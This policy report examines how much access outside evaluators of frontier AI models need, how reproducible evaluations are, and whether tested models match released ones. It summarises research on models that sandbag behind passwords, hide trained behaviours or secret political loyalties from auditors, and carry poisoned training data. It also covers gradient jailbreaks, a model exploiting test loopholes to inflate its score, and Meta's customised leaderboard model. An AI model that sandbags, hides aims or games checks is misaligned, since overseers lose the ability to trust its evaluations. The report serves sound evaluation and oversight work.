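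How much access an evaluator needs depends on what the evaluator wants to show. An ordinary customer account may be enough to show that a model can write working malware, but showing that it can't takes much deeper access, because failed attempts alone are weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. (The paper is older than the GovAI proposal on embedded evaluators and covers only tests of models.) The parts depend on one another. Long documents are little use to a team with three days, and a team short of time needs fewer repeat runs if it can see the probability the model gives to each possible answer. But one part can't fully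 replace another. Even a complete description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how the model behaves.

### What the Code says evaluators should get

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) lists what a company must give the people who test its model. It covers the company's own teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends it to external evaluators:

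- **Access.** Evaluators get adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its activations (the signals inside the network as it works), gradients (which show how a small change would alter the output), logits (the raw scores it gives each possible next word) and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards.
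- **Information.** They get the model's specifications, its system prompt (the company's standing instructions), relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
- **Time.** They get long enough to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code's example is at least 20 business days.
- **Resources.** They get enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, as well as adequate staff and engineering support.

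Engineering support matters because a tool that crashes halfway through a hacking task produces the same score as a model that cannot hack. The Code therefore calls for someone to inspect the results for software bugs and refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

The list is generous, but the terms "adequate" and "as appropriate" let the company make the first decision about almost every item. The company must also weigh the risk to the model's security, and it can require background checks for anyone who might access unreleased weights.

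Evaluators have often had less time than the Code's example. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had about a week with each of two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't build new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

### Three levels of access

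To make "appropriate" more definite, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. Each includes everything in the level before it:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries through an API; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; full reasoning; a switch for the safety filters | Further training on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks words; word probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and logits; training towards a goal the evaluator defines; the filters themselves |
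| Information | System prompt; available tools; topics in the training data; the company's assertions about its own tests; how its safeguards work and perform | Settings used in deployment; detailed test methods | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
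| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The Code allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. The paper matches these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. It treats AL1 as the minimum a signatory must provide and considers AL2 clearly within reach of the leading companies. Some companies had already provided parts of AL2. OpenAI had let outsiders train its models on their own data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had given government institutes in Britain and the United States several versions of their safety filters, with details of how they worked. The paper reports that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator was known to have tried white-box access on a closed model.

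The mapping is useful, but it probably sets the normal level too low. The Code's recitals state that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a company can conclusively rule out the risk by simpler means. On the paper's own reading, that makes AL2 the usual standard and AL1 the exception. AL1 also excludes fine-tuning, which the Code names both as a way to bring out a model's abilities and as an attack that safeguards may have to withstand. The Code also lists activations and gradients, which the paper puts beyond the state of the art. The levels therefore describe the access companies were willing to give in 2025 better than the access the Code calls for. The paper anticipates revisions as practice changes, and the embedded arrangements of autumn 2026 may already justify them.

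### The case against black-box testing

Most of this debate goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the fact that a language model has far too many possible inputs to search. Testers' results therefore depend partly on which prompts they think of. Black-box testers also can't study the model separately from its filters.

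Testers with deeper access can use a model's gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt push it towards a harmful answer. This lets them find attacks that look like gibberish and that no person would think of. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients on open models, then reusing the attacks on the closed ones. Testers with deeper access can also train the model further, which can bring out abilities that the developer tried to suppress.

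Casper and colleagues also hoped that internal access could provide evidence that a problem is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users' political views. Testers could read thousands of its conversations and still miss the flattery. But if nothing in the model's internal activity distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, it would have no basis for treating them differently. The paper acknowledged that methods for reading internal activity were still imperfect.

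*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the system being audited. Such testing works on any kind of model, shows how the system would behave in practice, and carries less risk than deeper access. These are good reasons to include black-box tests in every audit, but they don't show that such tests are enough, and the paper leaves open when an auditor needs more.

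When Google lobbied on the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Google had a point about source code, which reveals little about what a model has learned, but the weights and training data can reveal more.

### What each kind of access adds

Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts to break into a test network. An evaluator who sees only the outputs can report 50 failures and little else. The following results are invented, but they show how her conclusion might change as the company gives her more:

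1. She reads the model's full reasoning. In ten runs a tool crashed, and in another twelve the model decided that the task was unethical. The fifty failures now say much less about its ability.
2. She repairs the tool and tests a helpful-only version. It succeeds 6 times out of 50.
3. She trains that version on a few worked examples of similar break-ins. It succeeds 17 times.
4. She examines its internal activity during the remaining failures with a probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern such as deception. The probe raises an alarm in four runs. She now has a reason to look at those runs more closely, but no proof that the model was holding back.

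Reading a model's reasoning takes little effort and often explains a failure. But Casper and colleagues point out that language models' explanations of their decisions often don't accurately reflect how the models reached those decisions. A model might also leave its reasons for failing out of the text. Further training avoids this problem, because an evaluator who can get the model to succeed doesn't need to know why it failed.

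### Experiments in which deeper access changed the result

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues used eight published methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal signals.

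The original model answered 70 percent of the biology questions correctly. After treatment with the method that worked best overall, it answered 26 percent correctly, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised this to only 28 percent, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66. Across the eight methods, prompt attacks brought scores to between 27 and 39 percent, and tampering attacks to between 36 and 71. The model that scored only 36 percent after tampering had trouble producing fluent text. Fine-tuning was especially effective and could undo the treatment within 16 training steps.

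A tester who could only prompt the model would have reported that the dangerous knowledge was gone. A strict black-box tester could have run only three of the five prompt attacks, because the other two used gradients to find their prompts.

The result matters most for open models, which anyone can modify, and for closed models that attackers might steal or customers can fine-tune. For other closed models, the argument is less direct. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks generally did better than prompt attacks the developers had not prepared for, so an evaluator can use fine-tuning attacks to add a safety margin. They showed this only on small models, mostly with knowledge that someone had tried to delete.

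*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could catch a model that underperforms on purpose. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. The red team trained five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had to identify which models were underperforming on purpose.

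The blue team spent 160 hours working with transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified one model out of five correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly classified all three honest models as sandbagging. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two out of five correctly, which is still worse than chance.

The training was more useful than that score suggests, because a single worked example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so a jump in the score didn't prove that a model had been. This ambiguity is acceptable if an evaluator only needs to know what the model can do, because the training reveals the ability whatever the reason for the earlier failure. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags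 without having been trained to, and their study had only one blue team.

### Experiments in which it did not

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation, and it succeeded if any of them was correct.

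With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. With the best three sets of tools, all black-box, it succeeded between 51.6 and 58.0 percent of the time. In each set, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts that made the target continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation, or carry on from an answer someone else had begun. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the group of models that was easiest to audit. On the models trained most robustly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with these tools.

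An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. Reading the models' internal activity helped an AI auditor guess the secret, but writing the start of a model's answer and letting the model finish it helped more.

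Neither experiment shows that an ordinary customer account is enough. The successful methods use only inputs and outputs, but the company must let the evaluator write part of the model's answer or remove the usual chat format, which many public products don't allow. A more skilled investigator might also get more out of the same access than the *AuditBench* agent, a small model that often used its tools badly. The agent never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the investigations that offered it, and it followed false leads from noisy internal signals.

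These results also conflict less with the other experiments than they seem to. The agent in *AuditBench* could read and adjust internal signals but could not train the model further, and training worked best for both Che and Taylor. The evidence so far therefore supports giving evaluators the right to fine-tune a model, which is part of AL2, more than it supports giving them the full internal access of AL3.

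Information sometimes matters more than either. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models of three sizes to favor a particular politician. The models encouraged violence or sabotage when a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved normally. In the researchers' own test conversations, the models encouraged violence or sabotage about 70 percent of the time with such users.

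When auditors didn't know the politician's name, five black-box techniques never detected the behavior in 30 attempts each per model, even if the auditors knew what kind of user triggered it. The best technique detected it in only 17 percent of attempts once auditors knew the name.

The researchers then had an AI monitor rate 100 random samples of training data from each of several mixtures. When one sample in eight was poisoned, seven samples got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, three got the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. These counts are tiny. At one in eight, about a dozen of the 100 samples should have been poisoned, so the top rating probably missed more than half. But a single suspicious example can start an investigation, and the black-box auditors had nothing to start from. The study did not test white-box methods, and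 a more careful attacker might write training data that looks innocent.

Together these experiments suggest the least access that could answer each of the main questions:

| Question | Least access that can answer it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do this? | Queries through an API, if it succeeds | A failure settles little |
| Is the model unable to do this? | A helpful-only version, further training, and several weeks | Someone may later find a better method |
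| Do the safeguards stop ordinary customers? | Queries to the released version, with all safeguards on | A new attack may work |
| Which safeguard stopped the request? | A switch for each filter, and the filters' responses | Filters may work differently in combination |
| Would the safeguards survive if someone retrained the model? | Further training | The attacker may have more data or skill |
| Does it behave differently when tested? | Its full reasoning, and records of real use to compare with the tests | No method is reliable yet; internal signals may help |
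| Did someone train a hidden aim into it? | The training data as well as the model | Poisoned data may look harmless |

### What deeper access costs

A leak of the model's weights would do the most damage, but evaluators can do most white-box work without a copy of them. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators send their programs to the company's servers and get back only the results. Evaluators can also develop tests on a mock model and then run them on the real one. If they need unrestricted access, they can work on site.

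These arrangements don't remove the risk, because results can reveal a model's design. Researchers have worked out the size of a closed model's hidden layers from the word probabilities it returned, and some combinations of internal signals might let an attacker reconstruct weights. So a company has legitimate grounds to refuse some requests. Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for having someone else settle such disputes.

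Leaks of know-how are harder to prevent, as with embedded evaluators. But Casper and colleagues note that a company's own employees may be a greater risk, since AI developers regularly hire from one another. Companies accept that risk because they need employees, so the comparison will persuade a company only if it thinks it needs the evaluator too.

Some findings are dangerous, such as a list of working attacks on a model's safeguards. A malicious evaluator could also use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyber-attack. This version is one of the most hazardous things an evaluator can receive, and even AL1, the lowest level of access, includes it. Limiting outsiders to black-box access therefore doesn't avoid the problem, and companies need to check evaluators' security at every level.

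Giving evaluators access also takes staff time, which may matter most just before a release. Engineers have to build the secure connection, answer questions and supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this with standard terms and a single contact person, as other industries do. That seems plausible for AL2, since some companies already sell fine-tuning to customers. It is less certain for AL3, because the tools for giving private access to a model's internals are still slow and awkward on large models.

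### Protecting the evaluator's secrets

Evaluators have secrets as well as companies, though companies' secrets get most of the attention. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluation can fail if either side learns too much about the other.

They define the problem with sets. Let P<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator requires from the owner. Similarly, let P<sub>E</sub> be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R<sub>M</sub> what the owner requires from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> is not empty, meaning that the evaluator needs something the owner wants to keep private. The problem is mutual if P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> is not empty either.

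An evaluator needs internal signals that could reveal the model's design. The provider wants to watch the evaluator's work to make sure it stays within the agreed limits. A provider that watches also sees the test questions, and could train its next model on them by accident or on purpose. The Commission can guard against this by requiring the provider to stop logging the Commission's tests, but a private evaluator has no such power.

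Even knowing the test method can allow a company to distort the result. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise the conditions of an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when an outsider is testing its model and controls the model throughout.

When evaluators test a model through the company's API, the company could record every question. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set. The Code forbids signatories from storing or analysing an external evaluator's inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission, but the evaluator has no obvious way to check that the company complies.

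Deeper access can make it harder for evaluators to keep their tests private. The safeguards that Casper and colleagues propose keep the weights on the company's servers, where the company can also see the tests. An evaluator who works inside the company on a company laptop may have the least privacy for her methods, even though she may have the best view of the model.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest three ways to protect both sides' confidential information, but none is ready. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' information and pass on only what each needs, but companies would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Cryptography might one day prove that nobody recorded the tests, though Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that achieves this. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, had been used in an early demonstration,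 but the evaluator still had to learn the model's architecture.

There are two reasonable objections to so much secrecy. The public can't judge a test it can't see, and a company that knows the method can help improve it. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it could have helped ARC, now called METR, find more concerning behavior if it had known more about ARC's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could inspect the methods in private, and that a company can help by giving evaluators more information about the model instead. They accept that evaluators may then waste time rediscovering what the company already knows. At least where the questions aren't dangerous to describe, the best compromise is probably to publish the general method and keep the actual questions private.

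### What evidence would settle the question

The experiments above all used older open models with planted secrets, and most compared individual tools instead of complete levels of access. A better experiment would start with several copies of a current leading closed model. The model's developer would train some copies to hide an ability or an aim and leave the others unchanged. It would then randomly assign equally skilled teams to AL1, AL2 or AL3, allow every team the same number of days, and give only half of the teams at each level detailed information about the training data.

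The important comparison would be between AL2 and AL3. If teams with full internal access caught more of the altered copies without wrongly flagging more of the normal ones, companies would have a weaker case for refusing that access. If teams that could fine-tune the model did just as well as those with full access, the extra risk that full access poses to the weights would be hard to justify. The results for the teams with training data would show whether evaluators should press for documents before gradients.

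Planted behaviors may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise on their own, so records from real evaluations would matter too. Evaluators could record their conclusion after black-box tests and again after each further kind of access, then report how often it changed. The AI Office has already asked some developers how much access they give outsiders. If it also collected these before-and-after conclusions, it could base its decision about what "appropriate" requires on results rather than on what companies have so far agreed to.

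## Whether a second evaluator can get the same result

An evaluator with all the access she needs may report that a model broke into a test network in 18 of 50 attempts. A regulator should know whether another team would have found something similar before relying on that figure.

Evaluators can check a result in three ways. The first evaluator can *repeat* her own test on the same equipment to see how much the score varies between runs. Another team can *reproduce* the test on its own computers, using her tasks, code and settings. That team can also try to *confirm* the finding with different materials, for example by building a new network with different flaws. Reproduction can show that the result does not depend on the first team's machines, but it carries over any mistake in the tasks, which confirmation can expose.

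### What Appendix 3.1 asks for

Appendix 3.1 of the Code is the single sentence that requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, gives examples of how a company may show each:

- **Internal validity:** large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, repeated runs under different conditions, close reading of transcripts, and keeping test data out of training.
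- **External validity:** a description of the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from the real world.
- **Reproducibility:** peer review or reproduction by an independent party; secure release of enough data, code and documentation to the AI Office; or the use of public APIs, standards and tools.

The company can choose among these examples, some of which are more convincing than others. Running a public test with public software makes the result easier to reproduce, but the Code does not require anyone to have reproduced it. Appendix 3 also does not apply to the lighter tests that companies run during development.

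The drafters had few standards to draw on. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) noted in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that no standards existed to promote the quality of these evaluations, although the Act had already made the evaluations compulsory.

### Why the same test gives different scores

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and picks one partly at random. The temperature setting controls how often it picks a less likely word. In a long task, one different word early on can lead the model to open a different file, find a different clue and reach a different solution.

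In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three open models, each with two scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools) and at two temperatures. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

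Results on individual tasks varied even more than the averages. With one of the scaffolds, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent of the tasks in an average run. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five tries, but only 15.5 percent all five times. For a risk assessment, the 52.9 percent figure may matter most, because an attacker can usually try again.

**Computation.** Identical runs can give different answers even at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely word. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the chip and with how many other requests the provider is processing. When two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks. At temperature 0, one model's scores in the study still ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 percent. DeepSWE-preview's average with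 the other scaffold fell by about a third, from 31.4 percent at its recommended temperature to 20.4 percent at 0, and its runs were no more consistent.

**Prompts and tools.** In the same study, changing the scaffold made a much larger difference. Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of the tasks with the researchers' own simple scaffold and 34.9 percent with the other one, at the same temperature. Two competent teams could therefore get results almost 29 percentage points apart for the same model on the same tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5.5 did better in cyber testing when its scaffold used compaction, which preserves the important information from earlier steps as a task gets longer.

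**Token and time budgets.** Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can use on a task. *More compute, more capability* reports that scores rose when the UK's AI Security Institute raised those limits. The institute estimated the length of hacking task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the best current models complete 80 percent of the time. The estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On a set of health questions, however, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

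A budget also includes the number of answers a model may submit, so a team that accepts only the first answer is running a different test from one that accepts several. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, allowed up to 999 submissions in one attempt and used a second AI model to stop the attempt after three equivalent answers in a row.

The result can depend on how the tests are graded. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting loopholes in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. AI graders also make errors. Black, Arbeid and colleagues' *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* therefore asks people who submit tests to UK AISI's collection to use AI graders only to compare an answer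 with a known correct one. It discourages asking a model for ratings such as marks out of ten.

**The test environment.** Anthropic found that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a command line, did not match the official leaderboard. The scores differed because Anthropic's system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory, while the leaderboard's system allowed short peaks. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares the same model on the same tasks under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

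Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes and did not measurably change the score. Beyond that, the model could use methods that needed more resources and had been impossible before, which made the test easier. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processors and memory for version 4.0.

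A provider can change how it runs a model without announcing the change or renaming the model. For example, it might store the weights less precisely to save memory, or reduce the maximum input length. A second evaluator who runs the same test a month later may then get a different score. She can first run a few tasks and compare her results with published scores, but a mismatch doesn't show whether her results or the published scores are wrong.

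### How large a difference has to be

Some disagreement between evaluators is just chance, and a simple formula shows how much to expect. If a model passes a proportion *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is roughly how far the score would typically move if the evaluator drew a new set of similar tasks. The true score usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI Safety Institute, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 74 to 89 percent for a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly.

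Suppose a company's new model passes 62 of 100 hacking tasks and its older reference model passes 55. The standard errors are 4.9 and 5.0 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(4.9² + 5.0²), or about 7 points. The gap is also 7 points, so the new model could plausibly be anything from 7 points worse to 21 points better. With 1,000 tasks and the same pass rates, the standard error of the gap falls to about 2.2 points and the range narrows to between 3 and 11 points, so the new model is very probably better.

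The "similarly safe" exemption from external testing depends on such a comparison. A measured gap of 7 points on 100 tasks is compatible with a true gap of 21 points, though a company might argue that the measured gap is within the margin of error. Because the Code requires a safety margin, this uncertainty should count against the exemption. Otherwise a company could improve its chances of avoiding external evaluators by using a smaller test.

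The calculation changes if both models take the same 100 tasks. The tasks that both pass or both fail then say nothing about which model is better, and only the others count. If *b* is the number of tasks that only the new model passes and *c* the number that only the old one passes, the standard error of the gap is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

Say the new model passes 10 tasks that the old one fails, and the old one passes 3 that the new one fails. The gap is still 7 points, but its standard error is now only 3.5. This is better evidence of a real difference, though it depends on just 13 tasks. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would still happen about 9 percent of the time. If the models succeed on very different tasks, with a split of 30 to 23 for example, the standard error is back to about 7. The two totals don't show this split, so a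 second team needs each model's result on every task.

A team that repeats a test on the same tasks should usually come closer to the original score than the first formula suggests. In one of Bjarnason's set-ups, DeepSWE-preview passed 31.4 percent of 500 tasks. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, but the scores from the ten runs had a standard deviation of only 1.0. The formula's figure is larger because it includes variation from the choice of tasks, which stayed the same in every run. Running 100 tasks ten times doesn't reduce that variation, so it is no substitute for running 1,000 different tasks.

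Small improvements take many runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, detecting a 2-point gain took about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain took about 36. These numbers apply to one benchmark, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns evaluators to measure the variation in their own set-up before they treat a small gain as real.

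Repeating runs for precision also leaves less money for larger token budgets. The attempts in Bjarnason's study used about 430,000 tokens each on average. If each attempt used 10 million, 36 runs of 500 tasks would take 180 billion tokens, seven times as many as the whole study used. An evaluator looking for dangerous abilities should normally spend the money on larger budgets first, because no number of short runs will reveal an ability that appears only at 50 million tokens. UK AISI is trying to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, which would make this trade-off easier.

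### The record another evaluator needs

The fullest official list of what to write down is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide from July 2026. The network has ten members, including the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan. Under its guidance, an evaluator should keep:

- the model's version, the provider that ran it, any known details of how it ran, and whether the safeguards were on;
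- the version of the test, and the commit hash of the code (an identifier for one exact saved state);
- the prompts, temperature, reasoning effort and scoring rules;
- the number of attempts at each task, and how they were combined into one score;
- complete logs of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, and of any AI grader's decisions;
- a label that shows whether each run was for debugging, tuning or the final result;
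- the settings that the evaluator tried and rejected.

Rejected settings matter because if an evaluator tries twenty prompts and reports only the best score, that score will partly reflect luck. In its guide, the International Network calls tuning and reporting on the same tasks one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using a handful of tasks to explore, 70 to 80 percent to tune the set-up, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score. This split is hard to apply to small tests, since a test with 100 tasks would leave about 25 for the final score, with a standard error of around 10 percentage points. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

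The experiments on budgets and memory suggest some additions. OpenAI wants reports to include the number of turns, tokens and retries, the time taken and the cost. Anthropic recommends specifying both the resources guaranteed to each task and the limit at which the system shuts the task down. Black and colleagues recommend fixing the version of every piece of software, and replacing live websites with saved copies, so that the test stays the same from year to year.

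A record also has to cover how the evaluator planned the test. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) organizes its advice into design, implementation, execution and documentation stages. The suggestions, published two months before the final Code, are for both providers under the Act and external evaluators, and they aim at the same three qualities as Appendix 3.1. They also cover human uplift studies, which the network's guide leaves out. These studies are especially hard to reproduce because a second team has to recruit new participants.

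The network's guide covers automated tests of what models can do, but leaves tests of safeguards and most problems specific to AI agents to other documents. This is a bigger gap for the Code's purposes, because the risks of cyber-attack and loss of control depend heavily on what agents do. The network plans to pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

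None of this guidance binds companies. Under the Code, signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model's release, and give it to the AI Office on request. That description may leave out the logs and code another team would need to repeat the evaluation. The AI Office could obtain much of what is missing by asking for the items on the network's list, which a well-run evaluation should produce anyway.

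### What happened when others re-ran tests

Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool, re-ran public coding tests with each software project's history hidden and nearly all internet access blocked. The tasks come from real projects whose developers have since published the fixes, so a model might otherwise find a solution in the project's history or online. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the ordinary and stricter scores differed by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, but by 9.1 points for the newer Opus 4.8 Max and 7.5 points for Cursor's own Composer 2.5.

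Cursor has an interest in this result because it promotes its own private test, but Cursor's model also did worse under the stricter rules. The gap for Opus 4.8 Max is larger than the spread between identical runs in Bjarnason's study, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A team that faithfully reproduced the original test would have got the inflated score too.

Governments have worked together on testing since 2024. The American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes led the first exercise as a proof of concept (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud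 and cybersecurity (UK AISI, *International joint testing exercise*). The AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

These exercises gave the AI Office practice in running tests with other governments before it had any power to enforce the Act. But the participants set out to develop a common approach, so the exercises mainly test whether institutes can work from a shared method. In a harder check of reproducibility, one team would try to get the same result as another using only the other team's written record. That would show which details the record had left out, such as the memory limit that made Anthropic's scores differ from the leaderboard's.

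Evaluators also need to re-run old tests when they change their methods. According to OpenAI, when METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to different testing software, it reported the change and retested the models. Otherwise, readers could have mistaken an effect of the new set-up for progress in the models.

### Publishing tests or keeping them secret

The members of the international network agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that they have not agreed on what evaluators should share. A second team needs the tasks to reproduce a result, but publishing the tasks lets developers train on them, and a high score may then show only that a model remembers the answers. Some tasks are also too dangerous to publish.

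One partial remedy is a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that evaluators put in their test files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files, and evaluators can check whether a model has learned it. Black and colleagues require one in every test submitted to UK AISI. The string doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it. It also doesn't stop developers from using a published test to generate similar practice questions, a problem that ISED points out.

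Evaluators can also publish most of a test and keep the rest secret. Suppose they randomly select 100 of 500 tasks to withhold, and a model later passes 80 percent of the public tasks and 60 percent of the secret ones. The standard error of the gap is about 5 points, so this 20-point gap is strong evidence that the model has learned from the public tasks, while a 7-point gap could easily be chance. Withholding more tasks makes the check more sensitive but leaves outsiders with less to examine. The right proportion is in dispute, though ISED argues that withholding tasks reduces the risk substantially only if the share is large.

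A third approach is to share different amounts of information with different groups. The public would get a description of how the evaluators built and checked the test, perhaps with invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see the sensitive tasks under controls, and the developer would get the detailed findings it needs to fix the model. This fits the Code, which accepts secure release to the AI Office as evidence of reproducibility. The AI Office could then reproduce the test without making it public.

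A result has not been reproduced until someone runs the test again, even if the AI Office has the test on file. The office's small safety unit could not re-run every test in every Model Report, but it could re-run the one or two that matter most to a company's case for release. For the most important findings, it could also commission new tasks that the developer has never seen. New tasks cost more and make scores harder to compare with earlier ones, but they can reveal both memorised answers and flaws in the original test.

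## Whether the tested model is the one on the market

A test result describes one set of weights running with particular instructions, filters and tools. The provider may sell a different version from the one it gave evaluators, so a regulator may learn nothing about the product people use, even if two teams run the same tasks and get the same score. If nobody can show which weights, instructions, filters and tools were tested, the result is not evidence about any model on the market.

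### Llama 4 and the public leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. In its launch announcement, reproduced in Willison's *Llama 4*, Meta credited "an experimental chat version" with a score of 1417 on LMArena. LMArena is a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

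The version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that people could download differed from the one LMArena had ranked. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* reported that the released version placed behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when LMArena tested it. A post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

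Meta told reporters that the ranked version was a "chat optimized version we experimented with", according to AI News. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that "results were fudged a little bit" (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

The score of 1417 was probably a fair measurement of the model Meta submitted, but it was not evidence about the model Meta released. LMArena could correct the mistake because the released weights were public. With a closed model, outsiders might have noticed the different style, but they could not have run the weights themselves.

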